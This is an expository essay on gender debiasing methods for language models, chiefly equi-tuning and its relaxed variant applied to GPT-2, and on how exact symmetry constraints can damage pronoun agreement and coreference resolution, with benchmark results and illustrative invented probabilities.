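# Exact and relaxed debiasing of language models and the cost to coreference resolution

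## Pronouns, gender words and what debiasing changes

In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", "she" could refer to either person, since both could be women. A reader who picks the nurse because of the pronoun is relying on a stereotype. In "John phoned Mary because she was late", the reader needs the pronoun's gender to tell that "she" is Mary, because the sentence contains almost no other evidence.

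Debiasing means weakening a language model's reliance on stereotypes about gender, race and other group traits. For gender, a good method would change how a model handles the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, but not the one about John and Mary. Both sentences depend on the same word, so a method that makes a model treat "he" and "she" alike might repair one and break the other. Whether it does depends on what "alike" means and on a few distinctions that are easy to confuse.

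### Predicting words and linking them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "so long and thanks for". To generate text, the system draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. The model is trained by predicting each next word in a very large body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and patterns of word use this way. If the training text often continues "The professor said that" with "he", the model may come to associate professors with male pronouns only.

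Coreference resolution means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. A pronoun's antecedent is the earlier expression it refers back to, so in the sentence about John and Mary, the antecedent of "she" is "Mary". Other software, such as translation programs, depends on correct coreference resolution. Jurafsky and Martin mention a program that used "he" when translating a Spanish newspaper article about a female professor, because it had not identified whom the sentence was about.

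Gender is only one cue to a pronoun's antecedent. Recently mentioned people and grammatical subjects are also more likely antecedents. The verb matters too. In "John telephoned Bill. He lost the laptop," most readers take "he" to be John, but if the verb is "criticized", they take "he" to be Bill. Gender agreement in English applies only to third-person singular pronouns. It helps only when the candidates differ in gender, but then it is a very strong cue.

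### Producing a pronoun and reading one

A model produces a pronoun when it continues "The king laughed because" with "he". The preceding text contains all the information it needs, and a researcher can test this ability by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she". Reading a pronoun is a different task, because the pronoun is already in the text and the system has to link it to the right antecedent.

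Dedicated coreference systems output such links directly. Ordinary language models don't, so researchers can either ask the model in a prompt who the pronoun refers to, or replace the pronoun with each candidate and check which version the model scores as more probable. Emami, Trichelair and colleagues (2018), in *The KnowRef Coreference Corpus*, trained the language model BERT to use the second method. Substitution removes the gender cue that a debiasing method might have damaged, because a sentence like "John phoned Mary because Mary was late" no longer contains "she".

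The same test set can also measure either ability, depending on how researchers use it. WinoBias, described below, began as a reading test. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tests production with a version that has a blank in place of the pronoun, and scores which word the model puts there. Two papers that report "WinoBias results" may therefore have measured different abilities.

Changing how a model produces pronouns does not necessarily change how it resolves them. A method could make "he" and "she" equally likely after "The nurse laughed because" and leave the model's links between pronouns and occupations as stereotyped as before. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) scores production and coreference separately, which seems right.

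### Factual and stereotypical gender

"Woman" goes with "she" because of its meaning, while "nurse" goes with "she" because of who tends to do the job, or who people think does it. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) call these factual gender and stereotypical gender, and add that stereotypical gender varies across times and cultures.

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) draws finer distinctions. Lexical gender belongs to a word, as with "mother" or "Mrs." Referential gender belongs to a particular person in a text, and in English a pronoun usually supplies it. Social gender is the set of expectations that leads many people to picture a woman when they hear that someone's cousin is a librarian. From here on, "factual gender" covers both lexical and referential gender. The word "king" has factual gender because of its meaning, and the doctor in "the doctor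 finished her shift" has it because of the pronoun "her." A model that later refers to this doctor as "he" is making an error, however many male doctors its training text contained.

Names are a difficult case because "Mary" does not mean "female" in the way that "mother" does, and some people's gender isn't the one usually guessed from their name. Veloso and Schütze follow custom in the field and treat names as factual, as the John and Mary sentence does, but they concede that this assumption can be wrong.

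Limisiewicz and colleagues put numbers on the distinction. They gave a model prompts about various professions and recorded *y*, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". Each profession already had a factual score *x_f* and a stereotypical score *x_s*, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). They then fitted a straight line:

*y* = *a_s* · *x_s* + *a_f* · *x_f* + *b*

The slope *a_s* measures how strongly stereotype affects the model's pronouns, *a_f* measures the effect of factual gender, and *b* is a general lean towards "he". Ideal debiasing would bring *a_s* to zero and leave *a_f* high. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, *a_s* was 0.262 and *a_f* was 0.333 before any debiasing. Gender that is part of a word's definition therefore moved the model's pronouns only about a quarter more than an equally strong stereotype did. Veloso and Schütze also found that largely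 the same internal components carry both kinds of signal, so a method aimed at one may well affect the other.

### Invariance and equivariance

There are two ways to define mathematically what it means for a model to treat groups alike. A gender swap exchanges "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she", and leaves all other words unchanged.

A model is invariant if swapping the group words in its input doesn't change its output. For example, if an invariant model gives "nurse" a probability of 2% after "The man worked as a", it also gives "nurse" 2% after "The woman worked as a".

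Equivariance means that swapping the gender words in the input makes the same swap in the output. Suppose that after "The man said that" the model gives "he" 60% and "she" 5%. An equivariant model must then give "she" 60% and "he" 5% after "The woman said that". In symbols, with *g* for the swap and *f* for the model, invariance is *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) and equivariance is *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*). *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that marks out regions of an image. If the network is equivariant to rotation, turning the image by 90 degrees turns the marked regions by 90 degrees too. The paper's method, equi-tuning, imposes equivariance on a model that has already been trained.

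If pronoun probabilities had to be invariant, "he" would be exactly as likely after "The woman said that" as after "The man said that", and the model would have lost factual gender. Equivariance allows "man" to predict "he" however strongly, provided "woman" predicts "she" equally strongly. For a word that the swap leaves unchanged, such as "nurse", the two conditions are the same, which is probably why people confuse them.

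With coreference, it also matters which words change. If we swap both the names and the pronoun, "John phoned Mary because she was late" becomes "Mary phoned John because he was late", and the antecedent has a different name but the same position in the sentence. If we change only the pronoun, giving "John phoned Mary because he was late", the antecedent changes from Mary to John. But in the sentence about the doctor and the nurse, changing only the pronoun should leave the antecedent the same. Ignoring the pronoun's gender is therefore correct in some sentences and wrong in others, and the standard bias tests contain only sentences where it is correct.

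### How researchers measure coreference and its bias

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such test, the Winogender schemas. Each sentence contains a person named by occupation, another participant and a pronoun. In one template, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" must be the paramedic. In the paired template, the pronoun refers to someone who is already dead, so it must mean the passenger. The set has 720 sentences, covering 60 occupations with two templates each, two ways of naming the participant and three pronouns ("he", "she", "they"). Crowdworkers gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

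Only the pronoun varies, so any change in the answer between "he" and "she" is a mistake caused by gender. A rule-based system changed its answer on 68% of the he/she pairs, a statistical system on 28% and a neural one on 13%. The mistakes followed real gender differences in employment and exaggerated them. About 38.5% of American managers were women, but none of the three systems linked a female pronoun to "manager".

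Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced WinoBias the same year, in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). They built 3,160 sentences from 40 occupations and used US labour statistics to decide which jobs count as stereotypically male or female. "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" is pro-stereotypical because "he" refers to the physician, a mostly male job. Changing "he" to "she" makes the sentence anti-stereotypical, though the pronoun still refers to the physician.

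Resolving the pronoun in Type 1 sentences, like that one, requires knowledge of the world. In Type 2 sentences, grammar is enough. For example, in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot refer to the secretary, since English would then require "himself". A system passes if it does equally well on the pro- and anti-stereotypical halves of both types.

None of the three systems Zhao and colleagues tested came close. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds.

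| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 57.0 |
| Feature-based | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The gap averages 21.1 points and ranges from 10.6 to 39.2. Zhao and colleagues then closed most of it by retraining on gender-swapped text and adjusting the systems' word statistics.

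The last column gives scores on OntoNotes, which test general coreference ability. The English part of OntoNotes has about a million words of news, broadcasts, conversations and web pages, in which annotators marked coreferring expressions by hand. The usual score, CoNLL F1, averages three measures: MUC counts correct links, B³ scores each expression separately, and CEAFe compares whole entities. A debiased system that keeps its OntoNotes score has kept most of its general coreference ability.

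It may still have lost something on pronouns. OntoNotes scores count links between "the company" and "Megabucks" as well as between "she" and "Mary", so a loss confined to gender agreement has less effect on the total. A loss on "she" has even less, because only about a fifth of the gendered pronouns in the English training text are feminine. Zhao and colleagues also hid the names in the OntoNotes development texts and swapped everyone's gender, and the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They take this as evidence that ordinary text offers enough other cues for systems to ignore their bias. That is reasonable, but a consistent swap keeps every pronoun in agreement with its antecedent, so the system may still have relied on gender while handling men and women about equally well in such text.

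### A small gap can hide a bad system

A program that picks at random between the two people in each WinoBias sentence would get half the pro-stereotypical sentences right and half the anti-stereotypical ones. Its bias gap would be zero, so it would pass the test despite being useless for coreference resolution.

Real systems come close to this. The neural system in the Winogender study looked the fairest of the three, with only 13% of its answers changing. But much of that apparent fairness came from choosing the occupation regardless of context, which it did for 87% of male pronouns and 80% of female ones. The occupation is the right answer in exactly half the sentences, so a system that does this can get only about half of them right at best. The four accuracy figures that Rudinger and colleagues report for the system average roughly 46%.

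Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) tested models on *WinoPron*, a corrected and enlarged version of Winogender. They measured how often a model gets both sentences of a matched pair right when the pronoun stays the same and the correct antecedent changes. The two smallest FLAN-T5 models, general-purpose language models from Google, scored 0%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

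Debiasing itself can produce the same pattern. On the fill-in version of WinoBias, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reports that an earlier method, IG², brought the gap nearly to zero on Meta's Llama 3.2. But the model also began to put far more of its probability on words that were neither the stereotyped option nor its opposite, so the gap shrank partly because the model had become worse at English.

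The remedy is to read every gap alongside an accuracy. Gautam and colleagues go further and count an error as bias only if the model solves the same pair of sentences with some other pronoun, which shows that it can do the task. Many papers are less careful. For example, the main table of bias scores in *Dual Debiasing* gives WinoBias gaps without the corresponding accuracies.

Rudinger and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both say that their tests can reveal bias but cannot prove its absence, so even a system with good accuracy and no gap could still be biased. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also warns that WinoBias may have been in newer models' training text. Researchers still use both test sets. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), for instance, used them to check whether open models' confidence matches their accuracy, and found the match worse for female pronouns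 in most of the models.

### How far older systems leaned on gender

Winogender and WinoBias leave out the John and Mary case, so neither can measure what a system would lose if gender became unavailable. KnowRef comes closer to measuring this. Emami and colleagues collected sentences from Wikipedia, film subtitles and Reddit in which a pronoun follows two people, and changed names where necessary so that both people had the same gender. "Warren tries to apologize to Rose, but she refuses to accept" is trivial to resolve if you know that Warren is a man's name. If Wanda replaces Warren, the reader has to know that the person offered an apology is the one who can accept it. Both candidates are individuals, so whether the pronoun is singular or plural doesn't help either.

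On the 1,269 test sentences, five existing coreference systems scored between 0.49 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. People scored 0.92 on a sample of 100. The highest system score, 0.60, overstates how well that neural system performed, because the measure skips sentences where a system fails to choose one person, and this system failed to choose in 42% of the test sentences.

Emami and colleagues then swapped the two names in each sentence and counted how often the system's answer switched to the other name, as it should. The rule-based system never changed its answer. It relied mostly on a dictionary of how often each word occurs in masculine, feminine and plural contexts, so for "his" it tended to choose whichever name the dictionary recorded as more masculine, regardless of its position. The other four systems changed their answers 62% to 78% of the time. Emami and colleagues interpreted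 this as partial use of context, but that may give the systems too much credit, because a program that always picked the first name would change its answer every time and still get only half the sentences right.

KnowRef makes a good case that these systems had little else to use once gender and number cues were removed. It gives weaker evidence of how much those cues had contributed, because it reports a comparison of systems with people on the altered sentences, rather than a comparison of the systems' results on the altered and original sentences.

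Cao and Daumé compared accuracy on Wikipedia passages, each with a pronoun and two candidate names, before and after replacing "he" and "she" with "they" or with newer pronouns such as "xey" and "ze". Accuracy fell significantly for human annotators and dramatically for five coreference systems. Part of the systems' drop may have come from failing to detect the newer pronouns, which a system must do before it can resolve them. In a separate set of texts, the same systems detected at least 95% of "he" and "she" but only about 13% of the newer pronouns.

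The human result is harder to explain away. Cao and Daumé attribute it mainly to social stereotypes, though hiding the pronoun's gender also removes its legitimate agreement with a name like Mary. If they are even partly right, relying on stereotypes improves accuracy somewhat on real text, because stereotypes are sometimes true of the people described. Removing all stereotypical gender while leaving factual gender untouched could then still make a system get a few more answers wrong.

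## What exact symmetry between word pairs implies

Basu and colleagues wanted a language model to treat men and women alike without losing track of who is a man and who is a woman, so they defined fairness using equivariance. They applied it to a small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They worried that forcing the symmetry onto pronouns might interfere with coreference. Their formulas are simple enough to check this by hand, at least for short sentences, and whether it interferes depends mostly on which words are in the list of pairs.

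### Fairness as a word swap

The user first lists the equality words in pairs, such as man/woman, he/she and king/queen. All other words in the model's vocabulary, such as "engineer", "chess" and "book", are neutral words, which the swap *g* does not change. The swap works word by word, so "he is playing chess" becomes "she is playing chess".

Swapping twice restores the original sentence, so *g* and the operation *e* that changes nothing form a cyclic group of size two. "Group" here is the algebraic term for a set of reversible operations, not a demographic group. With three demographic groups, each list would have three words, *g* would move every word to the next place in its list, and three moves would restore the original sentence.

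Let *X₁* be a context and *X₂* a possible continuation. A model has what Basu and colleagues call group-theoretic fairness if, for every context, continuation and swap,

*P*(*gX₂* | *gX₁*) = *P*(*X₂* | *X₁*)

If the context contains only neutral words, the swap doesn't change it, so every continuation must be exactly as probable as its swapped version. For example, "he" and "she" must be equally probable after "The nurse said that". If the continuation contains only neutral words, its probability can't depend on whether the context mentions a man or a woman. If both contain equality words, the swap changes both, so the model can still use gender.

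The paper's example of this last situation is that "dad" after "he is a" should be as probable as "mom" after "she is a". But the accompanying list contains only man/woman and he/she, which makes "dad" and "mom" neutral. The definition therefore requires "dad" to be as probable after "she is a" as after "he is a", which surely no one intended. The slip is minor but easy to make, because words left off the list count as neutral, and the rule for neutral words is stricter.

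### The closest symmetric model

Equi-tuning takes a pretrained model *M* and finds the equivariant model *M_G* whose outputs differ least from it. For a language model, the input *x* is a context and the output *M*(*x*) is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Applying *g* to an output exchanges the probability of "he" with that of "she", and likewise for the other pairs. Basu and colleagues minimise

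Σ_g ‖*M*(*gx*) − *M_G*(*gx*)‖², subject to *M_G*(*gx*) = *g M_G*(*x*)

This is the squared difference between the old and new outputs, added up over all swapped versions of the context.

To solve it, use the constraint to replace *M_G*(*gx*) with *g M_G*(*x*). Reordering two lists of numbers in the same way doesn't change the distance between them, so applying the reverse swap *g*⁻¹ to both turns each term into ‖*g*⁻¹*M*(*gx*) − *M_G*(*x*)‖². Now ignore the constraint for a moment. The point with the smallest total squared distance to several given points is their average, so the solution is

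*M_G*(*x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g *g*⁻¹*M*(*gx*)

where |*G*| is the number of operations in the group.

This average also satisfies the constraint we ignored. For a swapped context *hx*, the formula gives (1/|*G*|) Σ_g *g*⁻¹*M*(*ghx*). As *g* runs through the group, so does *k* = *gh*, and *g*⁻¹ equals *hk*⁻¹. The result is *h* times the original average, as equivariance requires. Basu and colleagues cite a known result for this step, since mathematicians have long used this average, called the Reynolds operator, to make functions symmetric.

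In practice, the system runs the model on the original context and on the swapped one, swaps the second output back, and averages the two. For two demographic groups and a single word *w*, this means

new *P*(*w* | *x*) = ½ [*P*(*w* | *x*) + *P*(*gw* | *gx*)]

The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its next-word probabilities, so a model that is equivariant at each word also meets the fairness definition for whole sentences. Basu and colleagues call such a model EquiLM, or EquiGPT2 when they build it from GPT-2. They didn't train EquiGPT2 further after averaging.

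The closest symmetric model can still be a poor one, because "closest" refers only to the distance between lists of probabilities. *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper, gives an example from SCAN, a test in which a small network translates commands such as "run twice" into actions. "Run" and "jump" play the same role in these commands, so swapping them is legitimate. Averaging over the swap still cut accuracy on the validation commands from 99.1% to 62.5%. The training commands never combined "jump" with other words, so the swap probably turned commands the network could handle into ones it couldn't. In the original paper, 10,000 further training steps brought the averaged network up to 98.9%.

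### Four sentences

The cases below apply Basu and colleagues' definition and formula to kinds of sentences they didn't work through. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

Suppose the list pairs "man" with "woman" and "he" with "she". After "The man said that", the original model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.05. After "The woman said that", it gives "she" 0.50 and "he" 0.10. Equi-tuning averages the two probabilities for the matching pronoun, 0.60 and 0.50, and the two for the other pronoun, 0.05 and 0.10. After either prompt, the matching pronoun then has a probability of 0.55 and the other has 0.075.

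The averaged model preserves agreement and now handles men and women equally well. It gains on one version of the sentence what it loses on the other. If a collection of texts contained both versions equally often, the averaged model would predict the right pronouns at least as well as before, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Real collections usually contain more text about men, so the model could do slightly worse on them.

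The next sentence is "The man lost", where a likely next word is "his". A swap has to be one-to-one to be reversible, but some English pronouns don't pair up that way. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "lost her keys" but to "him" in "saw her", and "his" corresponds to "her" in "his idea" but to "hers" in "the idea was his". Basu and colleagues therefore left words like these out of the pairs for EquiGPT2. Every word outside the pairs counts as neutral, so "his", "him" and "her" became neutral.

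Suppose the original model gives "his" a probability of 0.40 after "The man lost" and 0.02 after "The woman lost". Because "his" is treated as a neutral word, it must be equally probable after both, and averaging gives it 0.21. If "her" starts at 0.03 and 0.37, averaging gives it 0.20. The model would then continue "The man lost" with "her" almost as often as with "his". "The man lost her keys" is a possible sentence, but it would usually be a mistake. Any exactly equivariant model built from this list would have the same problem, because the definition requires the equal probabilities and averaging only sets their value.

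The same gap in the list can also prevent the model from resolving pronouns correctly. Suppose the original model gives "man" a probability of 0.90 after the context "The man phoned the woman because the bank had rejected him. The person the bank had rejected was the". The swap exchanges "man" and "woman" but leaves "him" alone, so the woman now phones the man. The rejected person is still the man, and the model gives "woman" only 0.10. After swapping back and averaging, the probability of "man" in the original context is ½(0.90 + 0.10) = 0.50. The averaged model can no longer identify the antecedent, even though the list includes man/woman, because the swap changed the nouns but not the pronoun.

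EquiGPT2 treats a name like "John" as neutral because it isn't in any of the pairs of gender-specific words. Swapping the paired words therefore leaves "John said that" unchanged, so "he" and "she" must have equal probability as the next word. If their probabilities start at 0.60 and 0.02, both end at 0.31. The 2023 follow-up also proposes a weighted average, which gives more weight to whichever version of the context the model handles better. That wouldn't help here, because the two versions are identical and get the same weight.

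The definition treats "John" exactly as it treats "nurse". We want equal odds for "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that", but the constraint that removes the stereotype from "nurse" also removes the factual gender from "John". Other words in the context can still indicate the gender. If the list includes brother/sister, the swap turns "My brother John said that" into "My sister John said that", and a model that matches the pronoun to the noun will still choose the right one in both. The model can also remain consistent after its first choice. Once it has written "she" for John, the context contains a paired word and the next pronoun will probably be "she" too, so about half of its stories about John would be about a woman called John.

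The last case tests coreference: "John phoned Mary because he needed advice. The one who needed advice was". Suppose the original model gives "John" probability 0.90 and "Mary" 0.10, and reverses these numbers when the pronoun is "she". If the list includes he/she but no names, the swap changes only the pronoun. Both names are neutral, so the new probability of each is ½(0.90 + 0.10) = 0.50, and the pronoun no longer affects which name the model predicts.

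Adding John/Mary to the list changes the swapped text to "Mary phoned John because she needed advice. The one who needed advice was", and the right answer becomes "Mary". If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90, swapping back and averaging leaves "John" at 0.90 in the original sentence. The symmetry is still exact, and the model still resolves the pronoun correctly.

### When a swap does no harm

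The cases differ in whether the right answer changes along with the text. If *c*(*x*) is the right answer to *x*, the swap is harmless when *c*(*gx*) = *g c*(*x*), meaning that the right answer to the swapped text is the swapped right answer. Pairing John with Mary satisfies this condition, but leaving them neutral violates it.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this distinction correct versus incorrect equivariance, and describes an incorrect symmetry as "necessarily detrimental to learning". *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves lower bounds on the error that such a mismatch causes. For the unpaired names, the texts with "he" and "she" have different right answers, but the model must give the same output for both, so its average error over the two is at least one half.

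Exact symmetry therefore damages coreference only through pairs that are missing from the list or words such as "her" that have more than one partner. Basu and colleagues had good reason to worry about EquiGPT2, given the list they used, but that concern doesn't apply to every equivariant language model.

The effect of exact symmetry also depends on the task. If "she" follows "The nurse said that" more often than "he" does in ordinary text, a model that gives the two pronouns equal odds will predict that text slightly worse. This loss is intended. But in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", the symmetry is correct, because the pronoun's gender shouldn't affect the answer to who was late. A debiased model can therefore become worse at predicting text without becoming worse at coreference.

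### Can the list be complete?

Swapping whole sentences instead of separate words at least partly solves the problem with "her". Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, use fixed rules based on the neighbouring words. The rules replace "her" with "his" by default, but with "him" after a verb like "gave" or before a word like "tomorrow". For example, "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" becomes "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". Applying the swap twice restores the original, as a group of size two requires.

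Demir and colleagues use this swap to compare a model's answers during training, but it doesn't fit directly into the equi-tuning formula. The formula requires a partner for each possible next word before the rest of the sentence exists. In "The woman saw her", the partner of "her" would be "his" if the next word were "mother", but "him" if it were "leave".

One way around this would be to toss a coin before generating. On heads, the model continues the text normally. On tails, the system swaps the context, lets the model finish the passage, and swaps the result back. The probability of a continuation given its context is then ½[*P*(*X₂* | *X₁*) + *P*(*gX₂* | *gX₁*)], which stays the same if we swap both. This meets the fairness definition exactly, as long as the context doesn't break off at an ambiguous word. Basu and colleagues didn't try this method. Mistakes in the swapping rules would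 also affect it, and Demir and colleagues concede that their rules can fail on rare constructions.

Their rules also leave names unchanged, and names are harder to pair. Each name needs its own partner, so if "John" is paired with "Mary", no other man's name can be. English has no natural pairing of names, but an arbitrary one would probably work for made-up people, since coreference only requires names and pronouns to change together. Names that both men and women use, such as "Taylor", could stay neutral. Equal odds for "he" and "she" after "Taylor said that" seem about right, unless the text has already indicated Taylor's gender.

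Even a complete pairing causes factual errors about real people. Suppose the list pairs "Barack" with "Susan", and the original model gives "Obama" a probability of 0.98 after "President Barack" and almost zero after "President Susan". "Obama" is neutral, so equi-tuning gives it a probability of 0.49 in both contexts. No other partner for "Barack" would solve this, because the same facts aren't all true of any woman, so swapping the names can make a true sentence false even when it stays grammatical.

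Some ordinary words have the same problem. "Pregnant" has no male counterpart, so it must be treated as neutral, which means it must be equally probable after "The man was" and "The woman was". If its probabilities start at 0.0002 and 0.02, both end at about 0.01. The model then generates "pregnant" about fifty times as often as before after "The man was", and about half as often after "The woman was".

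Demir and colleagues' data give some idea of how common such exceptions are. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, and labelled a pair "dependent" if the correct answer should change. The answer could change because one version is factually impossible, the answer must list different people, or the risk of a disease differs. They labelled 379 pairs (15%) dependent, including all 82 pairs based on Wikidata entries about people and 87 of the 1,144 pairs from a set of health questions. These shares depend on the choice of sources and on labelling judgments that the researchers acknowledge are contestable, but they are still much too large for a method that allows no exceptions.

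Words can also have several senses. For race, EquiGPT2's list contains only the pair Black/White. If the swap applies wherever these words appear, "House" must be as probable after "the Black" as after "the White". Demir and colleagues exclude phrases such as "White House", "Black Friday" and "white wine" from their swap, along with quotations and computer code. A list of single words can't exclude such phrases, because whether "White" describes a person depends on the words around it.

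A more technical obstacle is that a language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, some of which are whole words and others only fragments. If a model stores "heir" as one token but builds "heiress" from two, no exchange of single tokens can swap them. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) debiases a different type of language model by pushing the probabilities of contrasting words closer together during training. This method doesn't need a reversible swap, but it still has to sort its lists of group words by whether they are compatible with the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as well as by part of speech and how common they are.

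The 2023 follow-up took its word sets from earlier lists that people had compiled, and suggests that neural networks might design better ones. *FairFlow* (2024) describes a system that generates pairs automatically. It learns to isolate the part of a word's internal representation that carries gender, replaces that part with the average for the other gender, and finds the word that matches the result. It repeats this for many occurrences of the word and keeps the most frequent result. This could find pairs that people overlook, but choosing the best partner for each word separately doesn't guarantee a one-to-one list, since "his" and "him" could both reasonably be paired with "her".

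A nearly complete swap looks feasible for sentences about invented people, provided that it works on whole sentences and includes names. It looks impossible for sentences about real people or facts that differ between the sexes, because the swapped text is often false. Basu and colleagues' relaxed version instead exempts some words from the symmetry.

### Why invariance costs more

The step that preserves agreement in equi-tuning is swapping the output back before averaging. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, leave it out. Their method takes a classifier, runs it once with each value of a protected attribute such as gender, and averages the two predictions:

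*f̂*(*x*) = ½ [*f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1)]

They tested it on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. These answers have nothing to swap back, and the average no longer depends directly on gender. On three standard datasets, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. The same average would work very badly for pronouns, as the invented numbers for "The man said that" and "The woman said that" show.

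| | "he" after "man" | "she" after "man" | "he" after "woman" | "she" after "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average after swapping back | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.55 |
| Average without swapping back | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.35 | 0.275 |

In the last row, the model is invariant. It favors "he" for everyone, just as often for women as for men.

No other method of achieving invariance could do much better. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on the error of any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, which means that its predictions are statistically independent of group membership. The predictor's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the true answer is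 "yes".

Suppose a predictor outputs "yes" at the same rate *q* in both groups, while the true rates are *b₀* and *b₁*. Its error is at least |*q* − *b₀*| in the first group and at least |*q* − *b₁*| in the second. For any *q*, the two errors therefore add up to at least |*b₀* − *b₁*|.

Zhao and Gordon don't discuss pronouns, but their theorem applies to them. Suppose the two groups are contexts with "man" and otherwise identical contexts with "woman", and the predictor must decide whether the right pronoun is "she". "She" is right at a rate of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, so under exact symmetry the two error rates add up to at least 1, and their average is at least one half. Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound is largest exactly when the correct answer matches group membership. A predictor that always gives the same answer reaches the bound, because it is always right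 in one group and always wrong in the other.

The bound counts both groups equally, however many examples each has, so an overall error rate can be much lower. Feminine pronouns are a small share of those in the OntoNotes training text, so a program that always chose "he" would be wrong about women every time but have an overall error rate of only about a fifth.

The bound doesn't apply to an equivariant model because the model doesn't have to satisfy demographic parity for pronouns, so "she" can be far more probable after "woman" than after "man". In the table's middle row, if we count only "he" and "she", the model chooses "she" 12% of the time after "man" and 88% of the time after "woman". For predictors without exact parity, Zhao and Gordon have a version of the theorem that subtracts the difference between these two rates from the bound. The bound then falls from 1 to 0.24, which is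 exactly the sum of the model's two error rates of 0.12. A perfect equivariant model would choose "she" 0% of the time after "man" and 100% of the time after "woman", so its bound would be zero.

When the pairing is right, equivariance guarantees equal error rates for men and women. Zhao and Gordon call this accuracy parity, and note that it allows a perfect predictor even when the task is to predict the group itself. For factual gender, accuracy parity seems the better definition of fairness.

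Demir and colleagues had a similar problem when training a chatbot. One of their methods penalises the model whenever its next-word probabilities differ between a prompt about a woman and the same prompt about a man. They point out that this also penalises harmless differences in names and pronouns. Their best-performing method swaps the gender words in an answer before comparing it with the answer to the other prompt, much as equi-tuning does with probabilities.

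The bound does apply to an equivariant model's neutral words, because equivariance and invariance are the same for those words. When the true rates differ between groups, exact parity forces a predictor to make errors. In a US census dataset that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000, so the error rates for men and women of any income predictor with exact parity must add up to at least 0.197. When they trained a network to hide gender, the difference between its rates of "yes" for men and women fell from 0.189 to 0.028 at the strongest setting, while the sum of its error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360.

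Exact symmetry makes a language model somewhat less accurate about who does which job, and many people would accept that. But EquiGPT2 also treats "his" and "her" as neutral words. The true rates at which these words follow "The man lost" and "The woman lost" are almost as far apart as they can be. The same is true of the rates at which "John" and "Mary" are the answer to who needed advice, when sentences with "he" are compared with sentences with "she". In both cases the minimum average error is close to one half, about the same as a coin toss.

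## The relaxed version: which words are exempt and what guarantee remains

Basu and colleagues also built a relaxed model, R-EquiLM, which adds a short list of exempt words, which they call "general words", to the paired and neutral ones. The symmetry doesn't apply to exempt words. If "his" and "her" are on the list, neither has to be as likely after "The man lost" as after "The woman lost". But the exemption covers only the model's output. When an exempt word appears in the input, R-EquiLM leaves it unchanged, just like a neutral word, and this matters a lot for coreference.

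### A vocabulary of four words

Basu and colleagues explain the method with a language of four words, A, B, C and D. A and C are a pair, like "man" and "woman". B is neutral and D is exempt. If the context is the single word A, the system works like this:

1. It makes the swapped context by changing A to C. A neutral or exempt word in the context would stay as it is.
2. It runs the original model on both contexts.
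3. It swaps the second output back by exchanging the probabilities of A and C.
4. For A, B and C, it averages the two outputs, as in ordinary equi-tuning.
5. For D, it ignores the second run and copies the original model's probability for the context as written.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model after A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
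| Original model after C | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| R-EquiLM after A | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| R-EquiLM after C | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

In the last two rows, the probabilities of A and C are swapped and B has the same probability in both, as the symmetry requires. D still has its probability from the original model. The probabilities no longer sum to one, which causes a problem discussed below.

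### The list for GPT-2

For gender, R-EquiGPT2 has only one pair, man/woman. The exempt words are "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him", and the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary is neutral.

Basu and colleagues give two reasons for exempting words. First, it is convenient, because a huge vocabulary is hard to sort into pairs and neutral words, and the user needs somewhere to put the words that fit neither group. Second, pronouns have complicated relationships with nouns, as in coreference, and enforcing the symmetry on pronouns "may affect the performance of language models" that have already learnt those relationships.

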